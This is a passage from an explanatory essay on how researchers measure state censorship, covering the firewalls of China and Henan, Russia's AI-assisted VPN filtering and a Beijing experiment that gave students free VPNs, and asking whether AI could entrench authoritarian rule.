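# What Measurements of State Censorship Show About AI and Lasting Political Control

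## Censorship, surveillance and how researchers measure them

Information control is what a state does to shape what people can read, say and organise. It includes censorship, which removes or blocks material; propaganda, which adds material that suits the rulers; and surveillance, which officials use to track who is saying and doing what. Most governments do some of this, but authoritarian governments, whose citizens cannot vote them out, do much more. Researchers have studied China's system, the largest, more closely than any other.

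No such system blocks everything the state tries to suppress, and the share that still reaches people is called leakage. Evasion is what citizens do to get past censorship, such as writing in coded language or using a virtual private network (VPN), software that routes traffic through another country so that domestic blocks do not apply.

Political control also takes money and work. Artificial intelligence might change how much, since software can read posts or recognise faces, which states have paid people to do. The question is whether AI reduces the money and work needed enough for control to last. Entrenchment is a lasting fall in the chance that anyone can remove those in power, and lock-in is the extreme case, in which their rule could go on indefinitely. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, the political scientist Rory Truex put a version of the question to two leading researchers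 on Chinese censorship, Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan, after Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could make repressive governments extremely hard to overthrow. Neither would predict the outcome. Pan pointed out that the models a state might use to sort through what citizens write are also producing far more text to sort, and said she had no idea which effect would be larger.

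### Fear, friction and flooding

The usual vocabulary for how censorship acts on people comes from the dissertation of Roberts (2014), *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*.

The state creates fear by jailing some people for what they say, which leads others to keep quiet. The punishment deters only people who hear about it. Guriev and Treisman (2019) note that many twentieth-century dictators killed or imprisoned thousands and deliberately publicised it. China's arrest of the dissident artist Ai Weiwei in 2011 is a more recent case, but it fits this pattern less well. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that censors also deleted online discussion of the arrest at a high rate.

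Friction makes information slow or tedious to reach, but not impossible. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its search results in China. The government blocked the company's uncensored Hong Kong search site and slowed its other services, so that only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3 per cent in 2013. Most of the young Gmail users whom Roberts interviewed that summer had moved to Chinese providers, and many did not know that the government was behind the delays. The few who did know tended to stay with Google as a small act of protest. This is why Roberts thinks friction works best when people do not notice it.

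Friction can also fall quickly. The US embassy in Beijing measured the city's air pollution every hour and posted the results on Twitter, which China blocks. The official Chinese figures were consistently lower. Anyone with a VPN could have compared the two, but very few did. Then, around the start of 2012, an organisation called Green Beagle began copying the American figures to an unblocked Chinese website. Within a month, residents sent the government more than 1,500 petitions for better data.

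Flooding crowds out unwelcome information with large amounts of other content. Roberts gives party slogans as an example. Chinese newspapers took up "harmonious society" together under Hu Jintao and did the same with "the Chinese dream" under Xi Jinping. Ordinary bloggers repeated the slogans, and a search of blogs on the portal Sina found about 71,000 mentions of "harmonious society". Flooding also works with posts by paid commentators or bots. In *China is weaponizing online distraction*, an interview with the political scientist Henry Farrell, Roberts said that friction and flooding both work because people are impatient, and most read whatever is slightly easier to find.

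In her account, China uses these methods on different groups. Friction and flooding are enough for most people, who have little time for politics, while the state uses fear against journalists and activists who get past them. The two groups end up knowing different things, which makes it harder for them to act together.

### Why rulers fear coordination more than complaint

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) summarises why the danger to a state lies in people acting together. Joining a protest is risky when few others come and much safer when thousands do, so each person's choice depends on how many others they expect to come. A complaint reveals one person's opinion, while a public call to gather, or news that a crowd has already formed, changes everyone's expectations at once.

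Complaints can even help a ruler by revealing which local officials are corrupt or incompetent before the anger spreads. King and colleagues found a matching pattern in the posts that Chinese censors deleted in 2011. The censors left up much harsh criticism but removed posts about events that might bring people together, whichever side the posts took. They heavily censored a false rumour that iodised salt protected against radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rumour was not political, but it had sent crowds out to buy salt. *Dilemma of Criticism*, a study of media censorship in China, accepts that the evidence for this pattern is strong but points out that it does not explain every decision.

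A ruler who frightens people into silence no longer learns what they are unhappy about. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) gave this trade-off its name, and describes a dictator who cannot tell whether people worship him or are only obeying an order to worship. The economist Timur Kuran calls the subjects' behavior preference falsification, which means saying in public what one does not believe in private. In December 1989, Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's communist leader, addressed a crowd in Bucharest that his own party officials had assembled. He apparently expected cheers, but the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

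It does not follow that repression makes rulers less safe, and Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*, built a small mathematical game to find out when it does. A ruler is either popular or unpopular. Neither he nor the opposition knows which, but both start with the same probability *p* that he is popular. Both then see a public signal, such as a crowd that cheers or jeers. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, and *q* rises with repression, because frightened people cheer. After a cheer, the chance that the ruler really is popular is

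*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

Suppose *p* is 40 per cent. In a mild regime where *q* is 10 per cent, cheering raises the estimate to 87 per cent. In a harsh regime where *q* is 90 per cent, cheering raises it only to 43 per cent, so the ruler learns almost nothing.

He then decides whether to mobilise his security forces, and the opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised. Mobilising is a burden, but a smaller one the more repressive the regime already is. Where repression is mild, both sides believe the cheers, so the opposition stays at home and the ruler faces no dilemma. Where it is severe, mobilising is so easy that he always does it, even when there is no threat. In between, if he was fairly likely to be unpopular from the start, the opposition gambles that the cheers are false and he gambles that they are real, as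 Ceauşescu wrongly did.

In this model, any technology that makes mobilising easier, including AI, would push a ruler towards using force routinely. But the basic version assumes that the ruler and the opposition have the same information, so it leaves out surveillance that informs only the ruler, which is the kind modern police forces want to buy.

### What control costs a ruler

Labour is the most visible cost of censorship. Yi-Ling Liu's *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (2026) follows a graduate who joined the Chinese microblogging platform Weibo as a censor in 2011. Software flagged posts containing sensitive words, and he decided which to delete. Each censor reviewed about 3,000 posts an hour, or one every 1.2 seconds, and earned 3,000 yuan ($490) a month, roughly a local carpenter's wage. King, Pan and Roberts (2014), in *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China*, estimated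 that private internet firms across the country employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors. The estimate is rough because it is based on a software supplier's advice to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. It also excludes the internet police and the government's paid commentators.

AI now does much of the initial screening for censorship. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes how software scans and flags content while people judge the ambiguous cases, and finds it unclear whether the total cost has fallen. A Taiwanese defence institute put China's spending on "stability maintenance" in 2019 at 1,331.7 billion yuan, above the official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. That figure covers public security in general, so it is far too broad to measure spending on political control.

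Equipment means cameras, filtering hardware, computing power and software licences. China has about 400 million surveillance cameras by Truex's count. A poorer government can buy or rent equipment from abroad, but Pan told Truex that the supplier can then cut off access.

A false positive is a harmless person or post that is flagged, and a false negative is a real threat that is missed. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call the choice between them "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A lower threshold for suspicion catches more opponents but also more bystanders, who may become opponents because they were flagged. In Pan's reading, Chinese officials tolerate a great many false positives to avoid a single false negative.

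The people and companies that carry out censorship orders may not want what the government wants, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Liu's censor grew uneasy after a train crash in 2011 and sometimes let through posts that he knew crossed the line. In *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, Miller (2018) used leaked documents from Weibo's parent company, Sina, and found that Sina disobeyed 16 per cent of government directives, mainly to avoid censoring more strictly than its competitor Tencent. Software could replace a reluctant censor, but the company would still have a reason to censor less than the government ordered.

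The last cost is damage to the economy, which is clearest when a government cuts off the internet altogether. Nobody knows how large the damage is. The monitoring firm Top10VPN put the worldwide cost of shutdowns in 2025 at about $19.7 billion, according to Context's *From Iran to Uganda, internet shutdowns batter economies*. For roughly the same twelve months, the Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* page gave a combined GDP loss of about $83 million, less than 1/200 of that figure. Even the higher estimate omits long-standing blocks, because Top10VPN stops counting a restriction once it considers it permanent. Still, the damage matters to officials who have to weigh it. Iran shut down its internet from 28 February to 26 May 2026. In September, a deputy communications minister said that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut off electricity in a crisis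 instead. *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (Digital Impact Lab, 2026) collected the remark from Iranian posts on X.

### How researchers get their data

The best-known way to measure censorship is to save posts before censors delete them. For their 2013 study, King and colleagues downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly and found that about 13 per cent had been deleted. This worked because the team's computers were faster than the censors, who read posts by hand and made most of their deletions within 24 hours. A filter that acts in seconds would leave nothing to save. The method also misses posts that a site held back before publication or that people were too frightened to write.

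To see the held-back posts, the same researchers opened 200 accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 posts of their own, as PDEL's *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* describes. They assigned the different types of post to accounts at random, so a difference in treatment must come from the text or from chance, not from who usually writes such posts. Two-thirds of the sites held some posts for automatic review. The team also set up its own social media site in China and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The software could single out users by their previous posts or last login, so sites may have treated the researchers' new accounts differently from established ones.

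Other experiments test how readers respond to censorship. In one that Roberts ran in Beijing, some participants clicked on a blog post and got an error page saying it had been removed, and she recorded whether they went on to another post on the same topic. Field experiments study people in daily life, for example by giving some of them a free VPN and comparing them with others who did not get one. These experiments measure effects on participants well over the weeks or months of the study, but they do not measure what would happen if a whole country had the tool. Researchers can also sometimes compare periods of lighter and heavier censorship. Roberts found that online discussion of self-immolations in Tibet lasted longer after those that happened at weekends, when censorship was lighter.

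Network probes use computers inside a country to request websites and record what loads. They can test thousands of addresses a day, but the results don't show whether anyone wanted to read those sites. A slow page or failed connection may also be an ordinary fault, and the Internet Society (2026) reports that deliberate disruptions are becoming harder to distinguish from other disruptions.

Procurement records, the notices and contracts that governments publish when they buy cameras or software, give dates, places and prices. They are evidence that a government bought the equipment but not that it used it, and the most sensitive purchases may never appear in them.

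Researchers can use app downloads to track censorship evasion almost day by day. VPN downloads in China rose after the government blocked Instagram in September 2014, and rose again after the Tianjin chemical explosion in 2015, according to Stanford FSI's *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*. But download counts don't show whether people keep using the software, and they miss copies shared outside the app stores.

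Leaked documents are the most direct evidence of censorship orders. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, analysed 1,403 secret directives and concluded that the propaganda authorities were banning fewer reports over time and steering more of them. A change in which orders people chose to leak could produce the same trend. Leaks can also be hard to authenticate. Weibo would not verify the shift logs that a former employee gave to the Committee to Protect Journalists (*The business of censorship*, 2016). China Digital Times, which publishes leaked directives, warns that officials sometimes give orders by telephone or in person, so the published wording may be inexact and the date may be that of the leak rather than the order.

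Secrecy distorts all of these sources, sometimes in different directions. Saved posts understate control because the most dangerous material is the most likely never to appear. King and colleagues suspected that the discussions they could not see were those of most interest to the government. Leaks probably overstate how strict the orders are, since people are more willing to risk leaking a shocking instruction. Surveys that ask about fear are distorted by it, because frightened people may not answer truthfully. Censorship may also be getting harder to count, because others can find the gap left by a deleted post, but only the user who asked sees a chatbot refuse, as Liu, Yu and colleagues observe.

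### Changing behaviour and keeping power

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people read, post or download and whether they protest, rather than whether rulers keep power. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin (2026), surveying research on nondemocratic regimes, list palace coups and the collapse of a ruler's own coalition alongside mass protest among the things that bring rulers down. A camera system that halved demonstrations might therefore do nothing to prevent a coup by a disloyal general.

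The train crash that troubled Liu's censor happened near Wenzhou in July 2011, when two high-speed trains collided and 40 people died. Millions of angry posts appeared on Weibo, and the censors could not keep up. Censorship failed severely by any measure of leakage, but the Communist Party stayed in power. The premier visited the site, the government admitted serious design flaws, and the former railway minister later went to prison for bribery. Ceauşescu's regime in Romania controlled speech far more tightly, yet it fell in days.

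## How national firewalls block foreign sites, and what gets through

A national firewall is filtering equipment on the networks that connect a country's internet users to the rest of the world. China's, usually called the Great Firewall, sits mainly at the country's borders, so it inspects traffic that enters or leaves China but not traffic that stays inside. Batke and Edelson point out in *Service-Level Censorship* that much of what an average person in China reads or posts never reaches the firewall. WeChat group chats and Weibo posts stay on domestic servers, where the companies censor them. The government uses the firewall to block foreign sites, which mostly don't take orders from Chinese censors.

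### One request for a blocked page

If someone in Shanghai tries to open hrw.org, the Human Rights Watch website, the request can meet three filters, all of which block the site. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) describes these filters in detail.

The browser first has to turn the site's name into a numerical address, so it sends a query to a directory server, part of the Domain Name System (DNS). This query is traditionally unencrypted, and when it crosses the border, the firewall reads the name and sends back a forged reply with a wrong address. Because the firewall is usually closer to the user than the directory server is, the forged reply arrives before the real one and the browser accepts it.

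Some users get the right address anyway. Their browser then connects to the real server and asks for the page. On an unencrypted connection (HTTP), the firewall can read the whole request, including the name of the site and any search terms. HTTPS encrypts the request, but the browser's opening message still gives the site's name in plain text.

If the name is on the list, the firewall sends both computers forged packets that make it look as if the other side has ended the connection, so both disconnect. Rambert, Weinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Chinese Wall or Swiss Cheese?*, found that for the next 90 seconds even harmless requests between the same two computers had a 50 to 75 per cent chance of failing. The GFWeb team found that for about 1,000 sites, most of them Google's or related to evasion tools, the firewall also silently discards traffic for up to 350 seconds. To the user, this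 looks like a bad connection, the kind of friction Roberts thinks works best.

Encryption makes this filtering cruder. Rambert and colleagues found no sign that the firewall decrypts HTTPS traffic in bulk, so the censors have to block all of an encrypted site or none of it. In 2014 people in China could open Wikipedia, though the firewall blocked many individual pages. By the time of the GFWeb study, the blocklist covered all of wikipedia.org.

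### Overblocking and underblocking

Overblocking is blocking harmless sites along with the intended ones, and underblocking is letting forbidden material through.

A badly written rule can block thousands of unrelated sites. To block torproject.org, the site of a well-known anonymity tool, the censors wrote a rule that matched any name ending in those letters, including mentorproject.org and ventilatorproject.org. *How Great is the Great Firewall?* (Hoang, Niaki and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that rules like this had blocked tens of thousands of unrelated sites. By 2023 the censors had corrected nine of the ten worst rules by adding a dot at the start of each, and GFWeb found little overblocking left.

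Rambert and colleagues measured how often the keyword filter, which searches unencrypted requests for forbidden terms, makes errors. They rented servers inside and outside China and sent requests between them that contained terms from Wikipedia titles and from the blocklists of Chinese chat apps. They repeated each request until they got the same result ten times in a row. The firewall missed up to 25 per cent of the requests it should have blocked and interrupted 1 to 3 per cent of those it should have let through.

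The second figure is small, but it applies to harmless requests, which are nearly all of them. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 requests contain a forbidden term. At these error rates, the firewall would stop seven or eight of them, miss the other two or three, and wrongly cut off 100 to 300 harmless requests. Real users probably see fewer errors, because the test covered only unencrypted traffic, a shrinking share of the web.

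Most routes across the border had similar levels of filtering, but traffic from a server in Pittsburgh to one in Shanghai had none, and traffic from a machine in Beijing to Paris had almost none. The firewall may have been switched off on those routes by accident or for a test. The team also suggests that the equipment may be overloaded and let through traffic it can't keep up with. If so, some of the leakage comes from a shortage of computing capacity, and a government could reduce that leakage by buying more capacity.

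### How much the Great Firewall blocks

GFWeb is a system that tests hundreds of millions of site names for blocking. The researchers put their own computers on both sides of the firewall. One computer sends the opening packet of a connection, then sends a request naming the site to be tested without waiting for an answer. The computer on the other side never replies, so any packet that ends the connection must come from filtering equipment. Each test uses a different combination of port numbers, so the researchers can tell which name triggered the block.

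Between February 2022 and September 2023, the team tested 1.02 billion web addresses across 694 million registered domains. The HTTP filter blocked 943,000 of these domains and the HTTPS filter blocked 55,000. Over the same period OONI, a project whose volunteers test sites, found fewer than 300 domains blocked by each filter, because it tested a far shorter list.

The DNS blocklist has grown. In the 2021 study, a system called GFWatch tested 534 million domains over nine months and found 311,000 blocked, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes an evasion tool. Many of these were variations on the same name. Counting only the shortest name that each rule covers, GFWatch found 138,700 then and a monthly average of 247,000 during the GFWeb study.

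These totals are a poor measure of how much people in China are missing. More than 98 per cent of the blocked domains ranked outside the world's 100,000 most popular, and the GFWeb team could sort only 79,500 of more than a million into categories, because many no longer existed or had nothing on them. A test of popular sites is more informative. *A Wall Behind A Wall* (Wu, Zohaib and colleagues, 2025) tested the 10,000 most popular domains from several Chinese cities in July 2024 and found that the national firewall blocked about 479, nearly 5 per cent. Tests from abroad found only 411. The firewall blocks some sites, including google.com and nyt.com, only when the request starts inside China, so studies run entirely from outside undercount blocked sites.

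### A second firewall in Henan

In August 2023, internet users in Henan, China's third-largest province by population, began to complain that they couldn't open sites that worked elsewhere in the country. Wu and colleagues investigated by renting servers in the province, and found a second firewall, closer to the user than the national one. It inspects traffic leaving Henan, even traffic bound for another Chinese province.

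From December 2023 to March 2025, with a seven-month gap in 2024, the team tested 227 million domains every week. Henan's firewall blocked about 4.2 million of them at some point, more than five times as many as the national firewall did.

| Filter | Measured by | Period | Domains tested | Domains blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, HTTP | Hoang and colleagues | Feb 2022 – Sept 2023 | 694 million | 943,000 |
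| National, HTTPS | Hoang and colleagues | Feb 2022 – Sept 2023 | 694 million | 55,000 |
| National, HTTPS | Wu and colleagues | Dec 2023 – Mar 2025 | 227 million | 741,542 |
| Henan, HTTPS | Wu and colleagues | Dec 2023 – Mar 2025 | 227 million | 4,196,532 |

One of the two national HTTPS counts is more than ten times the other. The GFWeb team had predicted that the HTTPS list would grow as more of the web became encrypted, and it may have done so. But the two teams used different methods, so growth may not explain the whole difference.

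Henan's total is so high because its rules were broad. On 19 January 2024, and again on 1 and 2 February, Henan's firewall blocked all 5,334 of the sampled sites whose names ended in .com.au, the usual ending for Australian businesses. For most of that February, it also blocked every .org.uk site in the sample. It blocked the websites of Texas, Alabama and the city of Seattle, which the national firewall did not block. Half of the sites that Henan blocked were accessible again within about three weeks, whereas the national firewall kept more than half of its blocks in place for the entire study. The researchers don't know why Henan kept adding and removing such broad rules. They speculate that the large share of business sites among those blocked is connected to a local banking scandal that led to protests in 2022.

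Henan's firewall also underblocks badly. In one test it reacted to all 1,000 forbidden requests, but a design flaw lets it read only one kind of packet. The team looked at an hour of traffic on an American university network, where only 19 per cent of encrypted web packets were of that kind, and concluded that the firewall may stop only about a fifth of the connections it targets. The figure is rough, because traffic in Henan may differ from traffic on an American campus. Still, the firewall blocks Australian shops while missing most of its targets, so it annoys people far more than it controls them.

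Nobody has yet shown how common provincial firewalls are. Wu and colleagues found none in six other cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, but they could test only from commercial data centres. Their Henan results come from a single internet provider. A network engineer in neighbouring Hebei told RFA (2025), a broadcaster funded by the US government, that Hebei, Tibet and Xinjiang had run similar systems for at least four years. This is one man's account, and Wu and colleagues did not test those three regions.

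### Russia's central filter

Earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues found that thousands of private internet providers in Russia each filtered in their own way. The state has since put filtering equipment inside the providers' networks. According to Псковская Лента Новостей's *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ для блокировки интернет-трафика, потратив более 2 млрд рублей* (2026), operators install these devices, known by the Russian abbreviation TSPU, on their own lines. An agency of Roskomnadzor, the federal media regulator, runs the devices as part of a central system that can slow traffic as well as block it.

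The system is also used for ordinary security work. Roskomnadzor's network control centre reported blocking 3,497 phishing sites and 1,451 malware sites in November 2026, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Роскомнадзор заблокировал около 5 тыс. вредоносных ресурсов в ноябре* (2026). That month the centre also found and corrected 1,222 violations of traffic-routing rules by organisations, so central control evidently requires constant enforcement.

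Much of the recent effort has gone into blocking VPNs. Meduza's *Russia steps up VPN blocking after parliamentary elections* (2026) says that ten VPN services reported tighter restrictions in a single week after the September 2026 elections. Blocking also seems to have become faster. Antipov's *Одна минута на 19 IP-адресов* (2026) covers an analysis of 1.3 million messages about VPN blocks, with a headline figure of 19 server addresses in one minute. These reports come from people who run VPNs and notice blocks quickly. They are good evidence that pressure has risen, but they don't measure the share of VPN traffic that the state stops, which a controlled test like GFWeb would.

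In November 2026 it emerged that Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion rubles adding machine learning to the filter. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) notes that the agency's planning document mentions a Russian-made model running on the agency's own infrastructure but gives no other details. Accounts of what the system does therefore rest partly on expert opinion. Dmitry Kuteinikov of the digital rights group RKS Global told Forbes Russia that the system's main task is to estimate, from outward signs, how likely it is that a connection is being used to get around blocks. He expects it to cause trouble even for VPNs that change addresses and disguise their traffic. Leonid Konik, of the research firm Comnews Research, thinks Roskomnadzor has so far reached only the basic stage of recognising known traffic patterns and does not yet analyse how connections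 behave over time.

Kuteinikov also expects the filter to mistakenly disrupt company VPNs and cloud services, according to The Moscow Times' *Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN* (2026). Roskomnadzor has not published an error rate to check this forecast against.

The Russian government is also preparing a way to block sites without a filter. Under draft rules from December 2026, the Digital Development Ministry would set the terms, with the approval of the Federal Security Service (FSB), for companies that register names ending in .ru, .рф or .su. Once a registrar withdraws a site's name, the name stops working everywhere (Meduza, *Russia could soon make some blocked websites disappear worldwide*, 2026), so a VPN doesn't help. But this method doesn't work against foreign sites with names registered elsewhere, which are the sites a firewall is meant to block.

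### Which costs fall with machine learning

The filters that GFWeb and Wu and colleagues measured compare names with a list, which needs no machine learning. AI is more useful for traffic that has no name to compare. Encryption hides what a VPN user is reading, but not packet size, packet timing or session length. Specialists who spoke to Forbes Russia said Roskomnadzor's system probably uses these clues. People could never sort a whole country's traffic this way.

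AI should also make it easier to keep the lists up to date. Rambert and colleagues found that only 78 of 451 terms the Great Firewall blocked in 2014 were still consistently blocked about six years later, while new terms covered recent events such as the coronavirus pandemic. In 2023, around the time China published draft rules for generative AI, GFWeb recorded a wave of blocks on domains with "GPT" in their names. A person or program has to find such sites and decide whether to block them. A current language model can read a new site in seconds, and it would probably also have spotted the missing dot in the torproject.org rule. In April 2024, Roskomnadzor was already planning to use AI to maintain its register of banned information.

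A large model can't easily run inside the firewall and assess each request, because there isn't time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the national firewall's forged packets came back after 18 milliseconds on average, and Henan's after less than 3. Whatever inspects live traffic has to be small and fast, and there has to be enough of it to handle the volume. The GFWeb team considers forging DNS replies the least resource-intensive kind of filtering and HTTPS inspection the most, since the equipment has to keep track of each connection and pick the site's name out of a longer message. Scoring the behaviour of every connection would presumably take even more resources.

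The Russian government plans to spend almost 60 billion rubles on filtering in 2027–2029, up from the 32 billion it had planned two years earlier for the same period, according to CNews' *На оборудование для блокировок интернета денег не пожалели. Бюджет увеличен вдвое* (2026). The increase is meant to let the state finish equipping the country despite rising prices and growing traffic. In 2026 alone, installing and upgrading TSPU devices was due to cost about 10.2 billion rubles, more than four times the price of the AI system. So far machine learning has been an added expense and has not reduced spending on hardware.

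Automation also helps people trying to get past the firewall. Researchers have built programs that repeatedly probe a firewall and automatically find the kinds of traffic it fails to recognise. GFWeb suggests that the long silent penalty may be China's response to these programs, because it slows the probing and can cause a program to report a gap that doesn't exist. The censors have also closed at least one weakness that researchers had published. Both sides have to keep paying for engineers, or for AI that does the same work.

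Economic damage is the hardest harm to reduce. A more accurate filter would do less accidental harm like that seen in Henan, but much of the damage comes from blocks that work as intended. China blocks Google, the programming tool Docker and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, so its own engineers lose access to them however precise the filter is. The government may be glad to accept some of this loss, since domestic AI companies launched rival services soon after the 2023 blocks, and GFWeb describes protection of local industry as part of the explanation. VPNs present a similar problem because companies use them to connect their offices, while citizens use the same technology to read banned news. Even a perfect VPN detector could not identify which of those connections the economy can do without. A government can license the ones it approves of, or it can cut off nearly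 everyone, as Iran did in 2026, and accept the economic damage.

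## Who gets around the blocks, and what it changes

Most people in China who want to read a blocked site can do so with a VPN. In 2015 VPNs cost at most $25 a month and some were free, yet few people used them. In an interview with the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that supports work against internet censorship, the political scientist William Hobbs and his co-author Roberts cited Roberts's estimate that 1 to 5 per cent of the population regularly gets past the Great Firewall. The firewall does not cover Hong Kong, so usage there suggests how many people in mainland China might use foreign sites if they were not blocked. Hobbs and Roberts calculated that about 1.7 per cent of Hong Kong's internet users posted on Twitter on a given day in 2014, about 65 times the mainland figure of 0.026 per cent.

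Of the few people in mainland China who got through to Twitter, only 39 per cent had set the service to Chinese, so many of them were probably foreigners or had studied abroad. They also talked about politics and technology more than people on Weibo did.

Few people get around the blocks, possibly because it is too much trouble. If so, a cheaper and easier VPN would give people access to much more information. Or people may not much want the blocked information, in which case a government can leave holes in its firewall at little risk.

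### A free VPN for Beijing students

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested these explanations by giving students a VPN and recording what they did with it. The economists recruited undergraduates at two Beijing universities in November 2015 and followed them until April 2017. They didn't mention VPNs when recruiting, so students who already cared about censorship had no special reason to sign up.

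Accounts of the experiment give its size as either 1,800 or 1,400 students. A total of 1,807 students completed the first survey. Of these, 331 already used an evasion tool, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 1,476 to groups. By the final survey, 1,372 of the original 1,807 remained, and most of the results are based on them. Stanford SCCEI's summary, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, appears to have rounded 1,372 to 1,400.

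The students who already had an evasion tool came from richer and better-connected families than the rest. They made up 22 per cent of the participants at the more elite university and 3.4 per cent at the other.

Of the 1,476 students in the randomly assigned groups, 313 got a free 18-month subscription to one of the best VPNs. Another 650 got the subscription and encouragement to read foreign news, 328 got only the encouragement, and 185 got neither.

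The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, the researchers sent newsletters that introduced foreign news sites and noted that they often report sensitive events differently. For the next two, they sent four quizzes that each paid $2.50 for a correct answer. Students could find the answers within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times*'s Chinese edition, which the firewall blocks. One quiz asked how much of China's underground water was polluted.

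Only 55 per cent of the students who got the VPN without encouragement activated it, although setting it up took less than a minute. When the researchers gave 100 students in the same study a free account with the video service Youku, 86 per cent activated it within a week.

The students who used the VPN regularly spent about 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, more than half of that time on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5 per cent of them regularly read foreign news, and the others did not start to over the following months. The researchers couldn't see what students read on social media, because those sites encrypt their traffic. But time on foreign sites did not rise when sensitive news broke, so students were probably not following the news there either.

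Fear does not seem to have been the main obstacle. The students knew that the service logged their browsing, yet 77 per cent of the men and 62 per cent of the women used it to look at pornography at least once. They also knew about censorship, since fewer than 1 per cent said they hadn't. Their reading of foreign news did not increase during the two months when newsletters told them where to find it.

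### What the quizzes changed

About 69 per cent of the students who got the encouragement activated the VPN, 14 percentage points more than among those who were given only the VPN. During the two months of quizzes, those who had activated it read the *New York Times* for an average of 5.6 minutes a week, and they kept reading after the payments stopped in March 2016. Over the following year, the encouraged students, including those who never activated the VPN, spent an average of 3.4 minutes a week more on the site than the students who were given only the VPN. That difference is about a quarter of the 12.9 minutes a week that the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States averaged.

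They read more when there was more to find out. Their reading time was 157 per cent above average the week the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore wealth, became public. Chinese media barely covered the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution. That week, these students averaged nine minutes on the site, compared with about two for students who had only the VPN, according to the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019).

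When the free subscriptions ran out, about 23 per cent of the encouraged students paid to renew, at a discounted price of $4.50 a month. Including those who said they would buy a different tool, 52 per cent expected to keep their access. Almost 21 per cent of the students who had received only the VPN also planned to continue, though they had read hardly any news, so students were paying partly for Google and entertainment.

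Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of foreign news. Someone who expects little from it never reads it, and so never finds out whether that expectation is right. The quizzes paid students to look once or twice, and many then trusted and valued foreign outlets more. Students may also have kept reading out of habit, and the researchers did not design the experiment to separate the effect of habit from that of the students' changed views.

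The reading changed what students knew and what they thought of their government. Encouraged students were 42.4 per cent more likely than the others to have heard of recent protests in Greater China, such as Hong Kong's Umbrella Movement of 2014. They rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10, a difference of 21 per cent. They expected China's economy to grow by 5.9 per cent in 2017, almost a percentage point less than the others did. The effects were larger for students who had known less or thought better of the government at the start.

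The researchers also ranked all participants together on these measures. The median encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile before the experiment to the 55th at the end. Lantern gives the second figure as the 56th in the published version of the paper.

Survey answers about politics in China are open to doubt, so the team tested at the start whether the students would answer frankly. It asked half of them only how many statements on a list they agreed with, which hid their answer to the sensitive one. On this measure, 69.7 per cent did not completely trust the central government. When the team asked the other half directly, 68.9 per cent said the same, so these students were apparently willing to be frank at that time.

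Uncensored news did not always improve the students' forecasts. Those encouraged to read it overestimated American growth by more than the others did, and their forecast for the Shanghai stock index was too low.

Their behaviour changed less than their opinions. They discussed politics more often, and more of them planned to apply to graduate schools abroad (13.5 percentage points above the 21.1 per cent of other students). But they were no more likely to report taking part in protests. If most people who lose faith in the government leave the country, they threaten it less than if they stayed and organised.

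### Why the news did not spread

A small amount of uncensored news could still inform a whole campus if the students who found it told everyone else. The students lived four to a room, which allowed Chen and Yang to measure how much roommates learned from one another. When a student read foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, each roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. News of the Panama Papers spread more, and among students without access, 56 per cent knew the answer if none of their roommates was in the encouraged VPN group, compared with 78 per cent if one was.

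Several things slow the spread of information. People who have never heard of an event cannot ask about it, so an informed student has to raise the subject, and may think doing so is risky or wrongly assume everyone already knows. VPN users also tend to room together. About three-quarters of the students who had an evasion tool before the experiment shared a room with at least one other user, which kept much of what they learned among people who could have read it themselves.

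The researchers then simulated giving every student at these universities a VPN and estimated how many would know about the Panama Papers. About 65 per cent would have known anyway. Free access alone raised that share by only 3 percentage points. Free access plus the encouragement raised it to 98 per cent, and it stayed above 90 per cent after the free subscriptions ended.

The last of these results looks optimistic because the simulation assumes that 72 per cent of the newly exposed students would pay to keep their access. In the experiment, 23 per cent renewed, and 52 per cent either renewed or said they would buy something else. The simulation also leaves out any government response, although the government would be unlikely to ignore a free VPN for every student in Beijing. In the published version, Chen and Yang (2019) conclude more cautiously that Chinese censorship may survive even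 if many people gain access to the open internet.

It is uncertain how far this applies outside two Beijing universities. The effects might be larger among elite students than elsewhere, because these students are more curious and better with technology than most people. But the effects might also be smaller, because the students were better informed to begin with and have more to gain from the existing system.

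### The Instagram block of 2014

Chen and Yang had to pay students to look at blocked news. Hobbs and Roberts studied a case in which the Chinese government unintentionally gave millions of people a reason to get a VPN.

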